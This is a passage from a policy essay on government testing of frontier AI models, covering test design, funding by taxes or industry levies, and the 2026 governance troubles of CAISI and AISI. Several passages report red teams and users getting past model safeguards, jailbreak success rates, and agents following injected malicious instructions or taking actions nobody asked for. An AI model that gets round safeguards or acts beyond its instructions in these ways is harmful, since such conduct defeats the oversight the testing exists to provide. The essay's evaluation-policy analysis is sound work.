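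The testing body can also screen every model quickly and study only the suspicious ones in depth. Suppose 4 out of 20 models are dangerous, and the screen flags 3 of those along with 4 harmless ones. The testers then study 7 models instead of 20, but the screen has missed one dangerous model. They can estimate how often the screen misses dangerous models by also studying a few randomly chosen models from the 13 it didn't flag.

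Rules for when to stop a test are most useful when the question is whether a model can do something at all, because testers can stop after one confirmed success. If a model takes over a network in 30% of attempts, they will need between three and four attempts on average. They should not then report a success rate, because the test always ends on a success, and dividing that one success by the number of attempts would give an average of about 52%. Stopping early can also distort comparisons between two models. Testers who check for a significant difference five times during a test, and stop if they find one, will see a false difference between equally capable models about 14% of the time instead of the usual 5%. Statisticians correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for each check, so a real difference takes longer to confirm.

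A body can publish a provisional verdict, with an expiry date, while it continues testing. Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* describes a similar proposal for drugs from the economists who studied the December approvals. Some of the drugs approved in busy periods would go into a "holding tank" for a second review before the final go-ahead. The economists also suggested spreading approvals more evenly over the year, but testing bodies can't do much of that because developers choose the release dates.

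Provisional findings suit a field in which estimates go out of date quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 how fast cyber abilities were growing, and within months two new models had "substantially exceeded" that estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. But readers may drop the word "provisional", or the testers may move on to the next model and never finish. An expiry date limits the damage, because an unfinished verdict lapses instead of gradually being accepted as fact.

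Testing after release gives testers more time, as well as evidence from real users and the work of outside researchers. Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities about two months after the announcement, when it could consider rival models that AISI had not been able to include in April. Testing after release is often good enough for dangers that a developer can still fix with an update. It is a poor substitute for earlier tests of open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public.

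### An example timetable

The illustrative timetable below uses an invented model and results. The developer gives a public body access on day 1 and plans to release the model on day 14. The body already has its tests and computers ready.

| Time | Work finished | What the body can claim | What it cannot claim yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Ten automated attempts on a simulated network, with two takeovers that staff confirm from the logs; 30 dangerous chemistry requests, all refused | This version can take over a weakly defended network | That the safeguards are strong, since a failure rate of 9.5% is still plausible |
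| Day 10 | 300 varied chemistry requests, all refused; a red team gets past the safeguards in nine hours | The model answers requests like these less than about 1% of the time, but a skilled attacker can get dangerous answers within a working day or so | How much the answers would help a beginner; whether the model attacks networks better than its predecessor |
| Day 60 | 42 network attempts each with this model and its predecessor; a second institute's replication; a short, harmless task that beginners try with and without the model | Whether there is a large improvement over the predecessor; how much the model helped with that one task, with a range of uncertainty | The effect on months of laboratory work; how often very rare failures happen |
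| Each later update | The day 1 tests again, plus the attacks that worked before | The update has caused no very large change on these tests | That the day 10 findings on safeguards still hold |

On day 1 the body tells the developer and the agencies that protect government networks about the takeovers. They have no reason to wait for a more exact success rate. On day 10 it issues a provisional verdict that expires on day 70, and the developer tries to block the red team's attack. The testers have four days to attack the repaired version. If they run out of time, the verdict should state that the original safeguards failed and that nobody outside the company has adequately tested the repair. A minister or regulator can then decide whether to ask for a delay.

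By day 60 the model has been on sale for more than six weeks and may already have lost its lead to a rival. The later work is still worth doing because customers keep using older models and the body learns how far to trust its quick tests. If the beginners do much better with the model than the chemistry scores suggested, the testers should change the day 1 tests before the next model arrives. A laboratory trial as long as the one in Boston, even if it had started on day 1, would have finished its last session on day 58, and nobody would have analysed the results by day 60.

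## Who should pay

A body that starts testing on the day a model arrives must already have staff, unpublished test questions and secure computers. The money for these can come from taxpayers, from the developer whose model is being tested, from a levy on all large developers, or from donors. Whoever provides it gains some influence over the body, so a government has to decide whose influence would do the least damage.

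| Source | Best argument | Characteristic failure | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Everyone benefits from the findings, and no developer can cut off the money | Politicians keep the budget too small, or cut it | AISI and CAISI |
| Payment by the developer under test | The company that creates the risk pays, and testing can expand without a new law | The developer takes its business to a more lenient tester | Anthropic's contract with Accenture |
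| Levy on the industry | Developers pay, but none of them pays its own examiner | The body comes to depend on the industry as a whole | The US overseer of company auditors |
| Gift or endowment | The money can arrive quickly, and an endowment can outlast a government | Donors lose interest, or have a stake in the findings | Meta's Oversight Board |

### What governments spend

A warning that a model can break into hospital networks is useful to every hospital, including those that paid nothing for the test. Private test-makers therefore tend to spend too little. Esposito and Zhang show this with an economic model in which a benchmark's maker captures only a share of its value to society. The maker stops spending once an extra pound brings it less than a pound, even if society would still gain more than a pound. If the total benefit grows with the square root of spending, for example, a maker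 that captures a third of the benefit will spend only a ninth of the ideal amount.

Their model also assumes that useful questions cost more to produce as AI improves, so a body with a flat budget could afford fewer of them each year. Some of their evidence that experts are scarce comes from micro1, a commercial platform with an interest in high prices for expert work, but governments have also struggled to recruit, which makes the shortage easy to believe.

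The main public budgets cover different periods and purposes, so they are hard to compare directly.

| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Initial funding for the British taskforce that became AISI |
| 2025 | About £66 million a year | AISI's running budget, by its own account |
| October 2026 | £120 million extra | AISI's testing, research and technical standards |
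| Fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | $10 million a year | CAISI and its predecessor |
| 2024 | About $10 million, once | An award to CAISI's predecessor from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pot for improving government technology |
| Bill of 2026 | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Proposed authorisation for CAISI |
| Proposals of 2026 | $100 million a year | A withdrawn amendment to that bill, and the draft Great American AI Act |

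HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million on 24 October, four days before the Budget, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say what period it covers. AISI's annual budget will rise by about 60% if it spends the money over three years, and almost triple if it has only one. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had asked for an increase, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). Technology companies have an obvious reason to want more public funding for AISI, since its testing costs them little.

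The American figures are much smaller. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the latest sum as "up to" $10 million, so the actual amount may be lower. The House science committee backed Jay Obernolte's bill to double the funding, but the bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

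Obernolte thinks CAISI will need "closer to $100 million a year". He proposed an amendment for that amount in committee in June, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the right figure was. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. A month later Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that CAISI needed more money, mainly to recruit people who could earn far more in the private sector.

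The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American public companies, also employs scarce professionals, so its staff costs give a rough idea of what a testing body's budget would buy. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* puts the PCAOB's personnel costs at $272.9 million and its expected year-end staff at 817, or about $334,000 a person. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 30 people, $20 million for 60 and $100 million for 300, with nothing left for computers.

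AISI is less short of money for salaries. Even if all of its first 100 technical staff earned £145,000, the usual maximum, they would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and taxes, less than a quarter of £66 million. But AISI can't match a multimillion-dollar offer from a developer without breaking the government's pay limits, so a larger budget would let it hire more people, but not necessarily the ones it most wants. CAISI faces a different limit, because Obernolte's bill caps how many technical experts it can hire. He proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment too.

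Computing costs can also use up a small budget quickly. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated company network, and comparing two versions of a model properly could take 42 attempts with each. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that comparison would cost up to $84,000. Repeating it for 30 models, on this one test, would cost about $2.5 million, a quarter of CAISI's annual appropriation.

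### When the examined company pays

Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should pay for checking their models because they create the risks and profit from the products. They also cite an economic argument that companies know more about their own risks than outsiders do, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. Both points justify charging developers, whether directly or through a levy, but direct payment is faster. Anthropic could hire Accenture's evaluators as soon as the two companies agreed on terms, while CAISI was still waiting for Congress to settle its budget.

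An evaluator who wants another contract may go easy on the client. California's ban on payments that depend on the result doesn't remove this danger, because the developer can still hire another evaluator next year.

Credit ratings provide a good natural experiment. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it also switched to charging borrowers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P switched, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

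S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer or the issuer had more to gain from a better grade, as with bonds that probably brought higher fees. In a summary published before the article, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category. This reduced the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. A change that small could matter a great deal to a developer whose model is just on the wrong side of a safety limit.

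The higher ratings may have been accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before 1974, or issuers may have given it better information once they were paying. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having the government sponsor ratings. It points out that even during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, mortgage securities with better ratings defaulted less often than those with worse ones.

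That shows the agencies could still put securities in roughly the right order, but not that the ratings were at the right level. If a teacher adds ten marks to every exam, the best students stay at the top, but some who should have failed will pass. An official deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know whether it meets the limit, which a ranking of models can't show. Kalkar and colleagues also describe how, before the crisis, a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency would go to another.

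AI evaluators may be under more pressure to please clients than the rating agencies were. An agency with hundreds of clients can risk offending one of them. An evaluator that specialises in the most advanced models has perhaps five or six possible clients, and could have to dismiss staff if it lost one.

### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers have tested a remedy for this problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required many polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit, and the factories choose and pay the auditors. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors and people at the plants said some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

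Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules and randomly selected the other 233 for a new system with four main changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
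- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within ten days.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

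Under the old rules, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report such a reading. Average pollution at their plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that puts different pollutants on one scale. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

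According to the researchers' policy report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), 73% of the old auditors' readings for one air pollutant fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the readings from the rechecks fell in that range. A testing body could look for a similar pattern in AI, and a supervisor should be suspicious if evaluators paid by developers keep finding that models fall slightly below a danger threshold.

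In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported higher pollution under the new rules than under the old ones. Better auditors moving into the new system therefore can't explain the results, and the auditors apparently already knew how to measure pollution.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of central payment. They think each part needed the others. If the pool had paid auditors well but nobody had rechecked their work, a plant could have bribed them. If the colleges had rechecked readings but plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought auditors business. Randomly assigned auditors who were paid less than the work cost them would have had reason to skip the measurements. Other evidence from the second year suggests that the accuracy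 bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize the bonus separately.

A related trial in the same policy report suggests that paying for more tests may not be enough. The regulator roughly doubled its own inspections at some plants, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited those plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues think the plants had little to fear from an inspection because any penalty was still several steps away. Paying for twice as many AI evaluations could be equally disappointing if nobody can act on the results.

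The Gujarat scheme would be harder to run for AI. Engineers agree on how to measure chimney emissions, so a recheck gives something close to a right answer. Two competent AI evaluators can reach different results in good faith, and a bonus for agreement might encourage them to use the same flawed method. A fund could instead base the bonus on blind tests. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms. With only four or five qualified AI evaluators, some of them with ties to the developer, there may be nobody left to choose from at random.

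Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that a committee choose the evaluator for its competence, and rotate the work when several qualify. Their fund would pay the evaluator in stages, for example when it delivers evidence that others can inspect. The evaluator would receive nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since either incentive could distort the findings.

A government could also make the developer pay without letting it choose the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require an outside review of a bank or other firm and can appoint the reviewer, while the firm pays. This arrangement needs no central fund and suits an occasional investigation after an incident. It works less well for regular testing, because the firm may still be able to delay payment or dispute the cost of work it dislikes.

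### How a levy works

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) shows how a government can collect money from an industry every year without letting the companies bargain over it. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The PCAOB (2025) describes itself as a nonprofit corporation. Each year it submits its budget to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Once the SEC approves the budget and the total charge, public companies and securities dealers must pay their shares. Larger companies pay more, and any company that refuses faces legal action.

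The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, of which the levy raises $306.0 million (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). Public companies pay $280.3 million of the levy and securities dealers pay $25.7 million. The levy funds only the PCAOB, which inspects auditors' work, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors. An AI levy could likewise fund only the body that oversees evaluators, or it could pay for the evaluations themselves, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

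The levy protects the PCAOB from any one company, but not from the SEC. In January 2026 the SEC cut the levy by 18.4%, the PCAOB chair's pay by 52% and the other board members' pay by 42%, CFO Dive reported. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the levy "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers", according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026), and called his agency's oversight a crucial check on the PCAOB's power. Somebody should stop a body with compulsory income from wasting it. But whoever approves the budget can also weaken the body, so a body funded by a levy still needs protection from politicians.

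The fees that drug companies have paid the FDA since 1992 carry a different risk. They pay for FDA staff to review the evidence from the companies' trials. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and fees cover most of the cost of reviewing medicines. The company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't take the application to another American regulator.

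Critics worry instead about the industry's collective influence. Congress must renew the law behind the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over performance goals, including how fast it will decide. Without renewal, the FDA would lose much of the money for its reviewers, so it has a strong reason to keep the industry content. These negotiations produced the review deadlines discussed earlier. But the fees also paid for many more reviewers, so some of the faster decisions came from extra staff rather than haste. A government could avoid this dependence by making an AI levy permanent and keeping developers out of negotiations over the testing body's methods and deadlines.

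New York has already put a levy of this kind into law. From 1 January 2027, the state's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will make the largest developers pay for a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the charge applies to companies that had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the charge covers "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the Act. These developers may not operate such a model in the state until they have paid their share, and a developer that pays late can owe a penalty equal to the unpaid charge.

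The New York Department of Financial Services knows how to run such a system, because the banks and insurers it supervises already pay its whole budget. It says it receives no money from the state's general fund. But the new office's job is to check developers' safety documents and incident reports, and it has no duty to test models, so its costs will be a poor guide to those of a testing body. The federal government, which opposes many state AI laws, may also challenge the charge.

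Clothing companies have shown that an industry can set up a pooled fund without a law requiring it. Under the International Accord, brands pay on a sliding scale towards safety programmes in textile factories. But a brand can decline to join, as a developer could in any voluntary AI scheme.

### A $100 million levy

A levy that raised the $100 million a year Obernolte wants for CAISI would be tiny compared with the leading developers' revenue, though nobody outside the companies knows that revenue precisely. In August 2026 Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion, but a report six weeks earlier had put it at just over $40 billion. Annualised figures project recent income over a whole year, so for a fast-growing company they can be far above what it earned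 in the past twelve months.

The table assumes that only these two companies pay, in proportion to their revenue.

| Revenue assumed | Levy as a share of revenue | OpenAI pays | Anthropic pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI $70 billion, Anthropic $65 billion | 0.07% | $52 million | $48 million |
| OpenAI $40 billion, Anthropic $65 billion | 0.10% | $38 million | $62 million |
| Half the first row: $35 billion and $32.5 billion | 0.15% | $52 million | $48 million |

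Even if both reported figures were twice the true ones, the levy would take only 15 cents from every $100 of revenue. The uncertainty matters more for how the bill is divided, because Anthropic's share changes by $14 million depending on which report about OpenAI is right. A law should therefore use audited revenue from a completed year.

It also has to define which revenue counts. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. If Alphabet joined the scheme and all of that revenue counted, it would pay about $72 million of the $100 million. If only AI revenue counted, Alphabet would have to separate it from its other revenue, and would have a strong incentive to attribute as little as possible to AI.

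Dividing the bill equally would be simpler but hard on smaller developers. Six companies would each owe $16.7 million, which is 3.3% of revenue for a company just over New York's $500 million threshold. At the 0.07% rate in the table's first row, the same company would pay about $370,000. A proportional charge is fairer, although it makes the fund more dependent on its two or three largest contributors. A reserve would help if one of them failed or disputed its bill. Kalkar and colleagues would set money aside for repeat tests and incident investigations, and would not let developers or the original evaluators veto its use.

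A levy can't easily cover everything a testing body does. CAISI examines open-weight Chinese models, whose makers may earn nothing in the United States and so pay no levy. Americans and Britons both need such tests, so taxpayers have good reason to fund them. Taxes also suit classified work and the permanent staff a body needs even when few models are being released. A levy suits the costs that rise with each new release, such as computing, replication and outside evaluators. Britain would find it harder than the United States to collect a levy, because most of the companies are American and might persuade their government to treat the levy as a trade dispute.

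### Gifts and free models

Donors can pay for work before a legislature has agreed that it matters. They can also support research that no developer would buy, such as a study showing that a popular test doesn't work. The usual weakness is that a donor can stop giving. An endowment avoids this, but only if it is very large. To spend $100 million a year by drawing 4% of its endowment, a testing body would need $2.5 billion.

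The donor may also be one of the companies under examination. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta finances it through a trust that the company can't revoke. The trust started with $130 million for six years, and separate trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. Meta therefore can't punish a single unwelcome decision by taking back the money. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still needs Meta to top up the trust, so it must keep in mind that its future funding depends on the company.

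The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, reduces the problem by taking money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. A similar arrangement could pay for AI testing methods that every evaluator would use. It would be less suitable for judging one sponsor's newest model.

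Developers can also contribute their products instead of money. OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged up to £200 million in credits for using their models to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The government is putting in £100 million, so the companies' contribution could be worth twice as much at face value. The credits are for the lab, not AISI. The lab's purpose is to use AI to detect biological threats, so it doesn't face the same conflict as a body that tests the companies' models. Even so, ministers will be accepting a large gift from two companies while deciding whether to regulate them.

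The announced sum may also overstate what the companies are giving up. Credits are valued at the developer's list price, but the developer's cost is the computing power needed to answer the requests, which may be much less. Credits can also tie the lab to the donors. If its scientists build their software around one company's model, switching to a rival later will take time and money, and the lab may end up paying full price for what it first received free.

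Free access creates a more direct conflict for a testing body, which already depends on developers for unreleased models. It would be strange to make taxpayers pay to find a company's mistakes, but a developer that gives free use can also limit it. At the assumed $10 per million tokens, a developer could add $84,000 to the cost of the network comparison described above by ending free use, without having to object to the test.

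A law could prevent this by requiring developers to supply enough free use of their models for agreed tests and repeat tests, without giving them a say in the results. Under a voluntary system, a developer could commit in advance to a fixed amount that it can't withdraw after a bad finding. The testing body should publish how much each company gives, and keep enough of its own money to finish a test if the developer's contribution runs out. Once a model is on sale, testers can pay for an ordinary account and check whether the model the developer gave them behaves like the one its customers get.

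## Who should govern the body and control its results

Even a testing body with secure funding answers to someone, who may be able to change its remit, replace its director or keep its findings secret. People who want the body to be more independent of government fear that politicians will use these powers when a finding is inconvenient. For example, testers might find a serious flaw in a model from a company that a minister is trying to persuade to build a data centre. If the minister can withhold the report, outsiders can't tell whether silence means the model is safe.

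People who want the body close to government reply that a distant one may have less information and less influence. They argue that its testers need intelligence about the attacks hostile states are preparing, and officials who will act on a finding the same day. Ministers, unlike the scientists, also answer to voters. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes this disagreement over CAISI. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts", while others think that working nearer the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

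The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Ministers can decide whether to block a dangerous model without controlling what the testers find. In 2026 the White House controlled both the decision to block and the testers' findings.

### CAISI in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he held the post for only four days. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, citing The Washington Post, also attributes his removal to his links to Anthropic, and adds that Burns had moved across the country and given up his equity in the company. A department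 official, however, told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided on a different direction while Burns was still joining. A rule keeping Burns out of tests of Anthropic's models would have addressed the reasonable concern about a director examining a company he had just left.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. On 5 May CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which also allowed tests in classified settings (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, and Transformer says the department gave no explanation. White House officials ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI, according to *White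 House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

After the president signed that order in June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times and Transformer. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda and work closely together. Some officials saw a struggle for control and complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its role.

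The halt was partial. After Kimi K3 came out in July, the result of CAISI's joint assessment of it with AISI became public. In October, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the centre and two security agencies published ten practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. But by August members of Congress were asking why the regular assessments had stopped, and in November those assessments had not resumed.

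CAISI also had little say in the year's biggest decision about a model. On 11 June Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, phoned the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, with concerns that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The next day the Commerce Department imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took both models offline. Officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said Anthropic had known about the weakness, released the models anyway and did not comply with the new order. Officials had already threatened controls after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company says it cut off the foreign customer without needing a threat.

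CAISI seems to have tested one of the models a few days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the tests hardly affected the outcome, which it attributes to rival presidential advisers and business leaders. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), however, a US official said that CAISI and the National Security Agency had rejected Anthropic's first repairs, which led to further fixes before the models returned on 1 July. CAISI therefore had some influence over when the ban ended, but little over whether to impose it. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. CAISI could have checked this before the ban by running Amazon's attack on rival models, which would have shown whether banning one company's models made sense.

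OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold at the same time. Axios reports that the company and the government held daily technical talks, and Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the delay and the later approval.

That month the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the list of participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI. Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always temporary, though in April the department had announced him simply as the next director. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts him as the third head of the centre to leave in about a year. The director of NIST took over as acting head. The department expected to name a successor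 within weeks but had not done so by November.

The administration also kept its framework for testing new models secret. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to release the main ones.

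On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton said it had 120 days to report on AI's risks and what the federal government should do about them, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found that the announcement did not describe the force's authority or give it a role in enforcing the companies' safety accord.

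In November two former officials told the Associated Press that an unnamed White House office had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. This could help the centre get the president's attention, as those who want it close to the White House hope. But because the reporting is informal, an adviser could ask for a softer finding in an unrecorded meeting, and Congress couldn't hold anyone responsible for the change.

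### Britain's reliance on American models

AISI has had firmer support from its ministers, though they can change its work without asking Parliament. When Rishi Sunak founded it, he promised research on everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Ministers dropped bias from its work when they renamed it in February 2025. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, arguing that a focus on security would protect citizens from people who would turn AI against Britain's institutions and democratic values. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anyone else would take on the work.

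Ministers dropped part of a public body's founding purpose in a press announcement, and no law required them to reassign the work. That way of making the change is a problem, even though a narrower institute may do better research and another body could study bias.

In September 2026 AISI's difficulties came from the US government. The institute said in a published letter, reported by The Indian Express, that according to Anthropic no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in an article carried by Business Standard. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official who defended the request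 by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The administration also said it wanted to be sure the models were secure before sharing them with partners, according to a Reuters report on CNA. An unreleased model that can break into networks is worth stealing, and each place that holds a copy is another target. But keeping AISI out may also leave a model less secure. Transformer reports that the technical documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies left out of these documents. Even so, AISI's testers evidently caught problems that the developers had missed.

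In October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models but named only Gemini 4 Argon, so outsiders could not tell whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely.

AISI and CAISI have a memorandum of understanding on shared research and testing, but it did not prevent the American request. AISI's early access now depends on the developer, the US government and relations between Britain and the US, any of which can change within a week. Britain can reduce the damage from losing early access, though it would still depend on all three. AISI can test open-weight models freely and buy access to commercial models on the day they go on sale, although a customer account doesn't allow testing with the safeguards switched off. It can also agree in advance with a developer what happens to a test already under way if the US government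 objects.

### Sharing tests between countries

Burnham told business leaders in September that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported. Shared testing is a smaller commitment than shared regulation, because two countries can run the same test and still write different laws.

Shared testing would help countries that have few testers and no developers of their own. It would also make a finding harder to suppress. If CAISI and AISI both know that a model can disable a hospital's network, a White House order for CAISI to withhold the result won't keep it from British hospitals.

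Sharing carries risks beyond leaks. A government that learns how to get around a model's safeguards could exploit the flaw, and its intelligence services may prefer that nobody fixes it. Few countries would want to give a rival that opportunity, and some would hesitate to give it to an ally. Sharing can also take time that testers don't have. If US agencies use all 30 days of a review period that ends at release, a partner that must wait for them to finish can't test the model before it is released.

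As a compromise, agencies in the developer's own country could have the first ten days, say, and partners could join for the remaining 20. The partners could work on the developer's servers so that the model never left the country. For the most dangerous abilities, AISI could send its tests to CAISI and receive the results without having access to the model. AISI would have to trust CAISI to run the tests properly, but it could partly check this by including a few questions with known answers.

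### Judging a rival's models

CAISI needs no permission to test Chinese open-weight models, but it works for a government that wants American companies to outsell Chinese ones. On 30 September 2025 NIST published CAISI's evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

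The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. In simulated attacks, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions that would derail their work. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

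Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, called the report a political attack in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. His objection counts against reading the report as proof of sabotage, but it doesn't weaken the jailbreak result, which measured something else.

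Other testers had reached a similar result. In January 2025 the technology company Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania, tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1 and got past its safeguards every time. They also succeeded 96% of the time with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. CAISI was therefore probably right that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. But Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI doesn't follow, because an American model did almost as badly on the Cisco test.

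Some of CAISI's questions also favoured one side. Under the president's AI Action Plan, CAISI had to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese narratives four times as often as the American models did. A fairer test would also have asked all seven models about misleading claims that suit Washington. CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. That comparison would be more convincing if the testers had named the American model before seeing the prices.

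The results can have commercial consequences. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a list that would bar Americans from using their software without a licence, according to Straight Arrow News. NDTV reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that the rules should deal with security risks and not shield American companies from competition. CAISI has since published assessments of two newer Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but, according to NDTV, has revealed little about its methods.

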